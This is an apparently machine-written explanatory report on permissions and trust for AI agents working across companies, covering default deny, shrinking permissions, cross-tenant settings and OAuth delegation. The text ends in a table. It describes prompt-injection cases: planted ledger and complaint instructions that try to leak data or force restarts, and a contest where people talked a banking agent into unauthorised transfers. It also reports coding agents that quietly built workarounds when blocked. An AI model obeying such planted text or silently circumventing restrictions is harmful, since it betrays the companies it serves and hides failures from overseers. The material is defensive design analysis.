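Runbooks also make default deny easier to write. Engineers define the actions they want to allow instead of describing every harmful one, and the gateway refuses the rest. As hoop.dev puts it, "The library becomes the policy." The post concedes that this does not help with unplanned debugging, for which it recommends read-only access. A small library also limits what agents can do, since a team with six runbooks gives its agents six tools.

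The benefit of a runbook depends on which inputs it accepts. Suppose "restart-service" takes a service name and a free-text field for extra options, and the script pastes both into a command line. Someone could then enter text that ends the restart command and starts another, so the runbook would again allow arbitrary commands. The reviewers approved the script, but the model now writes part of the command it runs. Google's short list of allowed programs for its code-writing agent had a similar gap.

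Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sapien* that a policy can easily constrain a payment tool that takes a recipient and an amount, because these arguments make the effect of the call explicit. It cannot do the same for a tool that runs whatever Python code it receives. The researchers turned off a tool of that kind in their tests.

Free text can do harm even if no program executes it. A "reason" field could carry customer data out of the retailer or carry planted instructions to an agent at the provider. It is safer to have the agent choose the service from a fixed list and give an incident number instead of an explanation. Silverlock's Cloudflare paper, *The Agent Access Model*, uses this approach for a finance agent that posts a nightly summary. The agent's result can contain only a status and some numbers. Trusted code stores the result and returns an ID, and the posting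 tool accepts only that ID.

### Permissions that shrink during a task

Silverlock's larger proposal is that what an agent has already done should limit what it may do next. Each task starts with a ceiling on its permissions:

C₀ = T ∩ P ∩ S ∩ R

Here, T is what an approved template for this type of task allows, P is the authority of the person or system that started the task, S is the authority of the agent service, and R is what the resource owner's policy allows. An action must be in all four sets. After each step, the remaining permissions can only stay the same or shrink, so Cₙ₊₁ ⊆ Cₙ. Silverlock calls this the Trust Ratchet.

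The finance agent must fetch a settlement report from a payment processor and compare it with two ledgers. It may also open support cases with a vendor. When the report arrives, the program around the model removes the agent's access to the processor and the support system, and shows the model the report only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. When the agent tries to do so, the program blocks the attempt, even though the task originally had permission to open support cases.

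Silverlock designed the ratchet mainly to prevent data leaks, but it would also help against the planted complaint about checkout. The incident agent could start with permission to request a restart and lose it on opening any text from the public. This is close to the privilege rule that David C passed on. The agent could still recommend a restart, but a separate task that had never seen the complaint would have to request it. Not even an engineer can restore a permission during a task. Silverlock admits that a broad ratchet will also block harmless actions, but does not report how often.

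In Sapien, which Tiffany and colleagues built, an earlier action can also make a later one possible. A policy describes permitted sequences of tool calls, and its conditions can refer to earlier results. For example, an agent handling a refund must first read the list of transactions, and can then send money only to someone on it. The retailer could similarly let the agent request "restart-service" only after "check-status" reports a fault in "payments-api", so that a complaint alone could not cause a restart while the service was healthy.

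### Fixed rules and model judgement

A fixed rule returns the same decision for the same request and facts, so engineers can test it in advance. It is also fast to check. Faramesh converts each proposed action to a standard form, checks it against policy and issues a signed permission, without which the action cannot run. On one desktop-class computer, the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 9.61 milliseconds. All 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed, and a million duplicate requests caused no action to run twice.

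These are good results, but Fatmi's lab built both the software and the test setup. The paper also reports a coverage score of 0.9993, which by its definition means about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permission. Fatmi attributes these failures to faults and malformed requests deliberately included in the tests.

In Uchibeke's contest, participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. With a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%). In 202 attempts, the model itself never tried to make the transfer. With the strictest policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. However, Uchibeke describes that policy as having no capabilities and a limit of zero dollars, so it would have blocked legitimate transfers too. The contest is decent evidence that code outside the model can block unauthorized transfers when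 the model is fooled, but not that a policy loose enough for real customers would have blocked them. Uchibeke founded the company that runs the software.

The Open Agent Passport evaluates each call separately, so an attacker could split one large transfer into many small ones. Similarly, ten restarts in a row could keep "payments-api" down even if each was permitted. The retailer therefore needs to limit how often its agent can request a restart.

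Fixed rules also require somebody to know in advance what the agent should do. That is hard for a general assistant, which might rightly send money when its user asks for a refund but should never do so when asked to summarize an inbox. Sapien instead has a model write a policy for each task. That model reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker cannot influence it through an email or a web page. Ordinary code then enforces most of the policy.

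Tiffany and colleagues tested these policies by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checking whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short tasks, Sapien ruled out 93–95% of attacks, compared with 83–87% for a simple list of allowed tools. On Toolathlon, where tasks are longer and the attacks used tools the task itself needed, Sapien ruled out 64.6% in the full test, compared with 32.4% for the list. Most of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of text, such as the body of a message, which fixed checks cannot evaluate. Writing the policy took an average of 148 seconds on Toolathlon, which is a long time during an outage. But the incident agent has only one job, so the retailer's engineers can write its rules beforehand.

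Oracle A-Team's *The Problem with Trusting the Model* describes a prototype built on the rule that "an agent never approves its own action". The prototype checks each action against both the user's request and company policy. An agent asked to show a sales report can read the file but cannot delete it, even if the user has permission to do so.

Google's *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) gives models a larger role by placing an AI reasoning engine on top of a "floor" of static policies. The engine can allow an action, deny it or issue a challenge, such as asking for a manager's approval. In the paper's example, an agent called SalesGenie has permission to read sales reports but tries to open a secret strategy document. An older check of identity and device lets it through. The new system detects that the document is highly confidential and that the user who prompted the agent works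 only on regional accounts. It asks the user to confirm the request and get approval from the team that owns the data. When the user fails to do so, the system restricts their access.

InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* (2026) reports a mostly skeptical reaction on the forum Hacker News, where one commenter wrote that "Non-deterministic access controls are a terrible idea." Non-determinism is less of a problem when the model can only add restrictions to the static floor. But Valente and Zalewski also imagine the engine dropping some challenges when it rates the risk as low, so a mistaken rating could remove a safeguard. Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva, calls the paper aspirational and notes that Google has deployed the system only internally. Google's *Going Beyond Zero* says early versions have improved the detection of access abuse.

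Beyond Zero also needs information about who works on what, which it gets from sources such as personnel records. The retailer has this information about its own staff, but the payments provider does not. A system like this is therefore more useful for deciding what to send than for deciding what to accept from another company.

### The cost of refusing

Default deny blocks some useful work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with and without restrictions like those companies commonly impose. The strictest setup limited network access to a fixed list of sites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Under it, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy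 prohibited.

However, most of the losses came on tasks where the restrictions interfered with the standard solution. Of the 82 tasks that were still possible, 50 had a standard solution that worked unchanged, and success on those fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the other 32, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A team can therefore find many of the conflicts before deploying an agent by running known solutions under the new policy. The retailer could do this by replaying last year's incidents against its rules.

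The same experiment reveals a weakness in applying the 1975 argument to agents. Saltzer and Schroeder expected mistaken refusals to come to light quickly, but an agent may carry on without telling anyone. Under the restrictions, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. Most of the additional failures came from timeouts or wrong solutions. In a closer study of two tasks, nearly all the extra cost came from agents building workarounds. The retailer's gate should therefore report refusals directly to a person and give the agent the reason. With such feedback, Sapien's agent resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry on Toolathlon. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refused calls were followed by a permitted one.

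A related objection is that people tired of refusals will grant far too much authority. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) warns that users are likely to approve broad increases just to make progress. It cites an analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. If the retailer's engineers respond to a failed restart by allowing "payments-provider/*", the default remains in place but blocks very little.

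Silverlock proposes reviewing permissions using records of what agents did. If a permission goes unused over many successful runs, the system suggests removing it. If the same refusal keeps causing legitimate work to fail, it suggests a wider permission. A person decides, and the change applies only to future tasks. This seems better than waiting for complaints, but it needs careful judgement. As Silverlock notes, an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency. For example, permission for a restart that the retailer needs twice a year would look safe to remove.

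More precise rules can also reduce the conflict. On Toolathlon, Sapien's agents completed more tasks than agents with a simple list of allowed tools, partly because Sapien could permit a sensitive tool for one narrow purpose, while the list had to allow or refuse the tool entirely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging such systems by their false denials, delays and burden on users, as well as by the attacks they stop.

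### Getting around the sender's check

The sender's check works only if every request goes through it. The Open Agent Passport runs inside the framework that operates the agent, and Uchibeke acknowledges that anyone who controls the framework can bypass it. Silverlock's model likewise cannot control traffic that avoids its enforcement points.

The retailer can make this harder by keeping the provider's credential away from the agent. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can misuse a credential that was never issued, however capable the agent becomes. If only the gate holds the credential, an agent that has been tricked by a complaint still has to go through the gate. But an attacker who takes over the gate also gets the credential, and an engineer might copy it into a script that makes no checks. The payments provider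 can't distinguish the resulting requests from properly approved ones, because they all carry the same valid credential, so it has to make its own decision before it restarts anything.

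## Opening a trust relationship by mutual consent

Before the payments provider can judge a request from the retailer, someone at the provider must have decided to deal with the retailer. *Opt-in trust* is a relationship that stays off until an authorized operator turns it on for a named peer. The retailer must also decide whether to deal with the provider, because the retailer's agent will disclose information to the provider and act on the replies. A careful design therefore requires both companies to agree first.

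### Two separate consents

*The NetClaw-to-NetClaw Federation Protocol (NCFED)* (Capobianco, Calcutti and Baker, 2026) describes how AI agents that manage computer networks for different operators can connect by mutual consent. The paper, published in July, is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual, experimental submission with no IETF consensus behind it, and it expires in January 2027. Three operators use the protocol daily to link their labs. The protocol is meant for small groups of operators who already know each other, so experience with it is weak evidence about larger networks. But the paper spells out each step of the consent process, which makes the protocol a good design to work through.

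Each system records two facts about a peer: whether its own operator has consented, and whether the peer's operator has. If the payments provider and the retailer used NCFED, the provider's record would be in one of these states:

| Provider has consented | Retailer has consented | State at the provider |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | `not_federated` |
| Yes | No | `consent_pending_remote` |
| No | Yes | `consent_pending_local` |
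| Yes | Yes | `federated` |

Either company can consent first. Consent applies to a peer's identity (its network number and router number), not its internet address. The retailer can therefore move to a new address without asking for consent again, and whoever gets its old address does not inherit that consent.

When the retailer's system opens a connection, it goes through these steps:

1. The retailer's system sends 13 bytes that include the identity it claims.
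2. The provider's system looks for its own operator's consent. If it finds none, it closes the connection without issuing a challenge, and preferably without replying at all.
3. If it does find consent, it replies with its own identity, and the two systems switch to an encrypted connection.
4. The provider's system sends a challenge, which is a random 32-byte number. The retailer's system signs it with a private key and returns the signature with a certificate that contains the matching public key.
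5. The provider's system checks the signature, and whether the key is the one it has on file for the retailer.

The signature is a *proof of possession*, evidence that the caller holds the private key. An earlier version of NCFED lacked it, so anyone who knew a peer's identity could impersonate that peer and use its permissions. The developers reproduced this attack between two test programs before they fixed it. The flaw resembles BodySnatcher, where an email address was enough to act as an administrator.

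Step 2 keeps strangers away from the more complicated code behind it. In a test, a stranger's identity got no bytes back, while a consented peer's identity got the 13-byte reply. That reply leaks a small amount of information. Identities are not secret, so an outsider who guesses the retailer's can learn that the provider has agreed to deal with the retailer. Without the key, the outsider can get further only if the provider has not yet recorded one.

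Some consented peers may run older software that sends no certificate. NCFED can admit them to a restricted tier, where they can show that they are online and exchange *capability cards*. A card lists an agent's skills and tools, its security controls and the family of language model it uses. A peer in this tier cannot call tools, delegate tasks, chat or announce a new address. The tier lets operators upgrade one at a time without an outage, but it also lets anyone who claims a consented identity read the card, which is useful to an attacker. Operators can turn on an "enforcing mode" that refuses peers without a certificate, which a payments company should probably do.

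The restricted tier has also caused an outage by giving a peer too little access. One build mistakenly left some properly authenticated peers in the tier. When one of them moved to a new address, the other system rejected its announcement about every 30 seconds, and a direct link between the two stayed down until the developers fixed the software.

Even in the `federated` state, the provider's system rejects every tool call from the retailer with the code `NOT_ALLOWLISTED` unless the provider's operator has also recorded a grant for the retailer. A grant can require a person's approval or set a budget and a rate limit. The retailer's first request for "restart-service" would fail until someone at the provider allowed that runbook, even though both companies had already consented to the relationship. Copilot Studio's Connected Agents switch combines the decision to consent to a relationship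 with the decision to allow actions.

An operator can end the relationship by *severing* it, which revokes the operator's own consent and drops the connection. The operator doesn't need to notify the peer or get its agreement. The draft is less clear about what happens if the operator later consents again. The peer returns to `not_federated`, which the draft's diagram defines as neither side having consented, even though the operator just has. Some implementations might restore the relationship immediately because the peer's old consent is still on record, while others might ask the peer again. Asking again is safer, since the peer may have had its own reasons to leave.

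### Trusting a key for the first time

A valid signature proves that the caller holds a certain key, but not that the key belongs to the retailer. Somebody has to establish that once, and an attacker who interferes at that moment may be able to pose as the retailer from then on. How hard such an attack is depends on how the two companies exchange keys.

**Out-of-band check.** An engineer at each company reads out the *fingerprint* of the company's public key over a channel an attacker is unlikely to control, such as a telephone call to a number already in the contract. The fingerprint is a short value computed from the key. If an attacker on the network substitutes another key, the fingerprints will not match. To succeed, the attacker would also have to take over the call or deceive one of the engineers.

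For peers at different companies, NCFED requires operators to confirm each other's network and router numbers before they consent, but it does not require them to compare key fingerprints. An attacker can therefore pass the required check by sending the correct numbers with the wrong key. For agents that belong to a single operator, Capobianco and colleagues recommend comparing fingerprints.

**Pinning on first use.** The receiver accepts the first key it sees for a peer without checking that it is genuine, stores it, and refuses any other key from then on. This protects every connection except the first. An attacker who intercepts the first connection can have their own key stored as the retailer's, and then use whatever grants the provider gives the retailer. If the real retailer later connects with its own key, NCFED refuses the connection and alerts the operator, who then has to find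 out which key is genuine, probably by telephone.

With a domain certificate, a public certificate authority confirms that a key belongs to whoever controls a domain name, such as the retailer's. An attacker who can interfere with the connection between the two companies would still have to take control of the domain or get a certificate authority to issue a false certificate. The receiver must also know which domain to expect, because otherwise the owner of any domain could present a valid certificate and claim to be the retailer. NCFED therefore requires the consent record to include the domain.

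However, NCFED checks the domain only of the system that accepts a connection. The system that opens it proves that it holds a self-signed key, which the other side pins. The peer with the lower identity number always opens the connection. If that were the retailer, the provider would never check the retailer's domain. An attacker might only need to connect under the retailer's identity before the retailer did, without intercepting anything. Capobianco and colleagues suggest giving the higher number to the peer whose domain needs checking, but only one of the two can have it. They also advise operators to restrict which addresses can reach the port, which would make it harder for an outsider to connect first.

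**SPIFFE bundle exchange.** SPIFFE is an open standard for giving identities to programs. Each trust domain has an authority that signs its programs' identities, and a *trust bundle* contains the public keys needed to check those signatures. Two companies federate by fetching each other's bundles and refreshing them regularly, so neither has to approve every new program's key by hand. A company can protect its bundle's web address with an ordinary domain certificate, and an attacker would then need a false certificate to impersonate that address. If the company uses a SPIFFE identity instead, the other company must get its first copy of the bundle some other way, and an attacker could replace that copy.

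A forged bundle does more damage than a single wrong key because it would let the attacker create an identity for any program in the retailer's trust domain, including programs that do not exist yet. But accepting a bundle, like consent in NCFED, should not by itself permit any action.

A retailer and a payments provider that already have a contract and each other's phone numbers can compare fingerprints in a few minutes. This becomes impractical with thousands of merchants, where domain certificates or bundles make more sense.

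### What a trust setting has to specify

"We trust the retailer" leaves a lot open. In the invented example, the provider might record the following:

| Choice | The provider's entry for the retailer |
|---|---|
| Direction | The retailer may send requests to the provider, but not the reverse |
| Transitivity | The retailer may not pass its permission to anyone else |
| Peer | The incident agent, not every system the retailer runs |
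| Actions and resources | "check-status" and "restart-service", both on "payments-api" |
| Expiry | The end of the current contract |
| Who may change it | Two platform engineers, who must both agree |

When two companies set up a link together, they can easily overlook which of them may send work to the other. OpenIntent's *Cross-Server Federation*, the documentation for a framework that passes work between agents on different servers, has each operator label a peer as "upstream" if it sends work, "downstream" if it receives work, or "peer" if it does both. If a retailer only sends work to a provider, the provider has no need to run anything on the retailer's machines and should not have permission to.

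If trust is *transitive*, it extends to any third company to which the retailer's agent hands a task. The provider has then in effect agreed to deal with companies that the retailer chooses, now and in the future. OpenIntent limits how many times a task can be passed on, and recommends a limit of one unless the task needs more. NCFED has no such limit yet. Its reference software does not pass tasks on, and its developers require anyone who adds that feature to add a limit first.

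Each entry should list actions together with the resources they apply to. Suppose the provider instead keeps one list of actions the retailer may request and another of services it may name. Later, an engineer wants to let the retailer roll back a reporting tool, and adds "rollback-release" to the first list and "merchant-reports" to the second. This unintentionally lets the retailer roll back "payments-api" too, because that service was already on the second list.

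A trust relationship without an expiry date lasts until someone ends it. NCFED's consent survives restarts and has no end date. *Control 2.17*, part of an April 2026 governance guide for financial firms that use Microsoft's Copilot, warns that grants persist by default after a relationship between two organizations ends. However, a permission with an expiry date might lapse during an outage, so the provider should remind both companies well in advance.

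The last row of the table protects all the others. If the incident agent could edit the provider's trust settings, an attacker could use a planted complaint to try to make it add a grant before requesting the restart. In Entra, Microsoft's identity service, only an account with at least the Security Administrator role or a suitable custom role can change the equivalent settings. Microsoft also lets customers set extra sign-in conditions for these changes and records them in an audit log.

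### Defaults in existing systems

Most operators accept many of the defaults, so the defaults matter as much as the available options. Of the systems compared here, Entra's cross-tenant settings and Active Directory, Microsoft's older directory software, mainly control how people from one organization get access to another's systems, while OpenIntent and OGP connect AI agents. Trilogy AI's *Five Layers of No*, a post by OGP's developer David Proctor, describes how an OGP gateway filters messages before they reach its owner's agent.

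| System | Default before opting in | What a basic opt-in allows | How to narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entra B2B collaboration | On for all other Entra organizations in the same Microsoft cloud | Not needed; users can already invite guests | Block by default, then allow chosen organizations, users and applications |
| Entra B2B direct connect | Off in both directions | Access that both organizations have enabled | Select users, groups and applications |
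| Active Directory forest trust | No trust | Any user in the trusted forest can authenticate throughout the other; SID filtering is on | Selective authentication |
| OpenIntent | Set by policy; the recommended default accepts only listed servers | A listed server can send work | Limit the direction, and the permissions and expiry of each task |
| OGP | Unknown peers refused | Six types of message, up to 100 of each per hour | Choose the types and rate for each peer |

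In Entra, each customer organization has a *tenant*, its own directory of users and settings. B2B collaboration lets users invite outsiders as guests and is on by default. B2B direct connect gives outsiders access without guest accounts, but it stays off until administrators in both tenants enable it. Entra does not accept multi-factor authentication completed in another tenant unless an administrator chooses to trust it.

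Any setting left empty for a partner takes its value from the tenant's general defaults, according to Microsoft's *Cross-tenant access settings API overview*. If an administrator adds the retailer and restricts it in only one direction, B2B collaboration in the other direction could still be open, which is easy to miss. Microsoft notes that it may change its service defaults.

An open default is hard to close later. Microsoft warns that blocking access by default could cut off applications that a business depends on, and tells administrators to check sign-in records first, although these sometimes go back only 30 days. The Australian Signals Directorate's model configuration, *Cross-tenant access settings*, nevertheless blocks all inbound collaboration by default. Microsoft also blocks B2B collaboration between organizations in its separate clouds, such as the commercial and US government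 ones, until each organization adds the other.

Active Directory has a different problem, because opting in is deliberate but allows too much. Administrators can create a trust between two *forests*, which are groups of domains that share one directory. Microsoft's *Enable Forest-Wide Authentication over a Forest Trust*, written for Windows Server 2008, describes the default as "unrestricted access" for any user in the trusted forest to available shared resources. Each resource still has its own permission list, but many of these lists admit all "Authenticated Users", a group that includes everyone at the other company once the trust exists.

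*Selective authentication* is closer to default deny. Microsoft's *Enable Selective Authentication over a Forest Trust* explains that it lets outside users reach only computers where an administrator has given them the "Allowed to Authenticate" permission. A security rule reproduced in ATO Pathways' *Selective Authentication must be enabled on outgoing forest trusts* requires this setting and rates its absence as medium severity.

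SID filtering protects against a peer that makes false claims about its users. A *security identifier*, or SID, is a code that Windows uses to recognize a user or group. Microsoft describes an attack in which an administrator in the trusted forest watches authentication traffic to learn the SID of a powerful user in the other forest. The administrator can then attach that SID to their own account, and the other forest will give the account the powerful user's rights. With SID filtering, which is on by default, the receiving forest ignores any SID that doesn't belong to the trusted forest. The principle that a peer should be able to vouch only for its own identities also applies to agents. The retailer's system can confirm that a request comes from the retailer's agent, but the provider should ignore its claim that a request comes from one of the provider's engineers.

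Under OpenIntent's recommended policy, a server accepts work only from servers on a list. Under the "open" policy it accepts work from anyone, and under the "trustless" policy it rejects all work. The list controls which servers may send work but not what they may request. The sending server specifies the permissions for each task, and the receiver can combine the sender's rules with its own stricter ones. Operators can also mark an agent as "private" so that it never appears in the directory, but a sender that already knows the agent's address can still send it work.

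OpenIntent gets a sender's public key from a file on the sender's own web server, so a signature check is only as reliable as the connection to that server. The sample file also lists the server's peers, from which an attacker could learn whom to impersonate.

OGP requires a person to approve each peer. By default, approval covers six message types, including conversations between agents and requests for information about shared projects. This is convenient for friends who collaborate, but conversations between agents can carry planted instructions, so a company might prefer to start with no message types allowed. OGP also records removed peers to prevent accidental reapproval. According to Trilogy AI, this works even if a peer returns with a new key, though the post does not explain how OGP would recognize a peer that had also changed everything else.

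Proctor reports 198 automated tests and a trial with three connected systems, and recommends OGP for individuals and small teams but not for financial systems. Like NCFED, OGP comes with a clear design but very little evidence of how people use it at scale.

### Opt-ins that let strangers in

An operator who chooses a peer carefully can still admit people they have never heard of if the peer acts for many customers and the trust setting does not specify which one.

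Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) often give an outside vendor access to their accounts, for example to look for wasted spending. The customer creates a *role*, a set of permissions that someone else can take on, names the vendor's AWS account in the role's trust policy, and enters the role's identifier on the vendor's website. That identifier is not secret, so an attacker can turn the vendor into a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, by signing up with the same vendor and entering the victim's identifier. The vendor's software then takes on the victim's role, which AWS allows because the victim's trust policy names the vendor's account, and shows the attacker the results.

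AWS prevents this with an *external ID*. The vendor generates a different ID for each customer and includes it in every request it makes for that customer. The victim's trust policy requires the victim's own ID. When the vendor works for the attacker, it sends the attacker's ID, so AWS refuses the request. The ID does not have to be secret, because the attacker cannot control which one the vendor sends. The protection therefore fails if the vendor lets customers choose their own IDs.

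The payments provider would face this problem if the retailer replaced its incident agent with an outside company that repaired faults for hundreds of shops. If the provider's grant named only the repair company, another of the repair company's customers might be able to enter the retailer's merchant number and cause a restart. The grant has to name both the repair company and the retailer it is acting for, and the repair company has to report truthfully which customer it is working for.

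GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated workflows for software projects, makes a similar mistake possible on a larger scale. A workflow can get a short-lived signed token from GitHub and exchange it for access to a cloud role, which is safer than storing a permanent key. But GitHub normally uses the same issuer for workflows in every project. The token's *subject* field identifies the workflow's project and often the branch. If the role's trust policy checks only that GitHub issued the token for use with AWS, the role accepts a workflow from anyone with a GitHub account.

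Small differences in the subject condition have large effects:

| Subject condition | Workflows that can use the role |
|---|---|
| None | Any on GitHub |
| `repo:retailer*` | Any in an account whose name begins with "retailer" |
| `repo:retailer/*` | Any in the retailer's own projects |
| `repo:retailer/incident-agent:ref:refs/heads/main` | Those on the main branch of one project |

A stranger can meet the condition in the version without a slash by registering an account called "retailer-tools", even though the condition appears to allow only the retailer's own projects. The last version is much safer, although its safety still depends on who can change the main branch.

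Microsoft's newer identities for AI agents create another path between organizations. An organization can publish a *blueprint*, from which other tenants create agents. In an example from Datadog Security Labs, a subsidiary uses its parent company's blueprint to create an agent that helps staff regain access to their accounts. The agent can read user details and change how people sign in, and an attacker could use these permissions to take over any account in the subsidiary's tenant. The two tenants need no relationship with each other for this to work.

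The subsidiary has agreed to this agent but may not realize whom else it is trusting. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can use all the agents created from it, in every tenant. The subsidiary's security therefore depends on how well the parent company protects the blueprint. *Control 2.17* sensibly recommends refusing agent identities from other tenants by default and then adding trusted tenants by name. However, an administrator who reviews only the list of trusted tenants could miss an agent whose blueprint never required a trust relationship between tenants.

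### Amazon, Meta and the missing way to opt in

A dispute between Amazon and Meta shows what can happen when a receiver wants to choose which agents it deals with but has no agreed way to do so. On September 8, 2026, Meta released Muse, an AI agent that does tasks such as shopping and booking appointments. As The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026) explains, Muse connects to a service's public interface if there is one, and otherwise uses the website through a browser, as a person would. It asks the user to confirm purchases.

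Amazon prohibits other companies' automated shopping tools, so its terms amount to a default-deny rule. Amazon asked Meta to remove it from Muse, Meta's AI agent, and Meta declined. According to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026), Amazon began blocking Muse on the night of September 20, and shoppers who used it saw a series of pop-ups about the terms of use.

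Amazon and Meta disagree about whose consent counts. Meta's Muse acts for a customer who has an Amazon account and has asked it to buy something. Amazon argues that the store must agree too, and compares Muse to food delivery apps, which usually have agreements with restaurants. Amazon also objects that Muse can reach customers' order histories and appears to store their passwords. Meta replies, in Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them.

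US law has not settled the question. In a similar case about the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent, a federal appeals court ruled on August 4 that, under the anti-hacking law, the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. The Paypers reports that the court did not decide whether such an agent breaches Amazon's terms of use. Amazon relies on those terms in its message to Muse users.

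Amazon requires agents to get its consent before using its store, but its Buy for Me feature makes purchases on other brands' websites unless those brands opt out. Unlike Muse, Buy for Me identifies itself. But Amazon has a commercial reason both to require consent for its own store and to assume it from other brands. Default deny protects a receiver's systems, and it also lets a large receiver keep out a competitor's agent.

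Amazon's rule is also hard to enforce. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* reports that Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their web requests, which Muse left out. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine compares such a requirement to "asking someone to state their name at an unmonitored door", since the text proves nothing. According to the piece, Amazon instead recognized Muse by its traffic patterns, a method that can fail when those patterns change. The piece argues that no widely adopted protocol lets one organization's agent identify itself to another organization.

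Under NCFED, Amazon would have withheld its consent, and its system would have closed the connection. That works because NCFED peers connect to a separate service and must identify themselves. Muse uses the same website as everyone else, with a real customer's login, so Amazon cannot refuse it by default without also refusing the customer.

A shared protocol would not have made Meta and Amazon agree. In *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, Herrera (2026) reported on November 25 that the companies were discussing a deal, with advertising and search results as the main issues. Herrera puts Amazon's advertising business at $68.6 billion a year, and an agent that goes straight to a product could bypass the ads. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has not ruled out admitting outside agents but wants a "fair exchange of value". Shopify, whose software runs many online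 shops, has agreed to let Muse complete purchases.

A protocol could let Amazon allow Muse some actions without admitting it fully. Amazon might let Muse check on deliveries but not place orders, or let it place orders only up to a certain price. To enforce such limits, Amazon would have to recognize Muse reliably and know which customer it was acting for. Muse would therefore need a credential that other agents could not use, rather than a line of text that any program can copy.

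## Credentials that carry authority to another system

The quickest way to give the retailer's incident agent access to the payments provider is to copy a person's access token into the agent's settings. Suppose the token belongs to Maya, an engineer at the retailer who has an account with the provider. It is probably a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who has it. When the agent asks to run "restart-service", the request appears to come from Maya, so the provider cannot apply stricter rules to the agent than to her. The provider's logs will show that she restarted "payments-api" at 03:12, when she was asleep. The agent can also do everything else that Maya can, such as changing the bank account that receives the retailer's money. Anyone who finds the token in a log file or tricks the agent into printing it can do the same.

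*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) calls an agent with a person's full permissions an "over-privileged deputy". A better credential would identify both Maya and the agent, permit only the restart, and be useless if stolen. OAuth, the set of standards behind most "sign in and allow access" screens, can do much of this.

### Naming the person and the agent

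In OAuth, an *authorization server* issues access tokens, and other services accept them. Many of these tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed lists of statements called *claims*. One claim identifies the token's *audience*, the only service that should accept it.

Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, defines how a program can trade one token for another. At the retailer, this would take three steps:

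1. The agent sends the retailer's authorization server a *subject token*, which represents Maya, and an *actor token*, which represents the agent.
2. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Maya. It can refuse.
3. If it agrees, it issues a new token that names both of them.

The main claims in the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.retailer.example",
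  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "incident-agent" },
  "scope": "restart-service"
}
```

In *delegation*, the new token's `sub` claim identifies the person and its `act` claim identifies the agent. The token exchange standard also allows *impersonation*, where the new token has no `act` claim and looks as if the person were using it directly. Token exchange therefore doesn't guarantee that a receiver can recognize an agent.

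If the incident agent hands the job to a sub-agent, the server can record both by nesting one `act` claim inside another. RFC 8693 tells receivers to base access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as informational only. It also doesn't require each actor to sign its own step, so a receiver has to trust the issuing server's record of the whole chain. In the Google case, a public agent triggered a restricted one. A nested `act` claim could have recorded the public agent's part, but a receiver following the standard would not have used that record to refuse the request.

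### Getting a token from the other company

The provider has no reason to let the retailer's server issue tokens for the provider's own systems. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe a way for each company to issue its own. In the invented example, it works as follows:

1. The agent looks up the address of the provider's authorization server.
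2. It asks the retailer's authorization server to exchange its current token for an *authorization grant* addressed to the provider's server. Despite the name, this is a short-lived token, not a recorded permission.
3. The retailer's server checks its policy and either refuses or returns a signed authorization grant.
4. The agent presents the authorization grant to the provider's server.
5. The provider's server checks the signature, the audience and the subject. It then applies its own policy and either refuses or issues an access token.
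6. The agent presents the access token to the provider's runbook system and asks for the restart.

The provider must already trust the retailer's public key, which the retailer could have shared when the two companies set up their relationship. The provider's server must refuse the request if it cannot identify the subject.

Either server can change the claims as they pass through. Schwenkschuster and colleagues give the example of a bank that sends a payment gateway a customer's transaction limit but leaves out the account type. The retailer's server also has to check that the agent isn't asking for more than its original token allowed, and the provider cannot see whether it did. The provider can limit the agent to what its own records permit for the retailer, but not to what Maya is allowed to do inside the retailer.

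The authorization grant is a bearer token, so anyone who steals it could present it to the provider. Schwenkschuster and colleagues suggest making it expire quickly (after 60 seconds in their example), accepting it only once, and requiring the agent to authenticate separately. They also advise that the provider's server not issue *refresh tokens*, because the agent could exchange them for new access tokens even after Maya's session at the retailer had ended.

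### Cross App Access

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) adapts this method for companies that already share a sign-in system. The approach is informally called Cross App Access. Suppose the retailer's engineers sign in to the provider's dashboard through the retailer's *identity provider*, the service that handles staff logins. That service can then issue an authorization grant that lets an application act for one of those engineers. The retailer's administrators can see and block connections that applications would otherwise make directly with each other.

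| | Identity chaining | Cross App Access |
|---|---|---|
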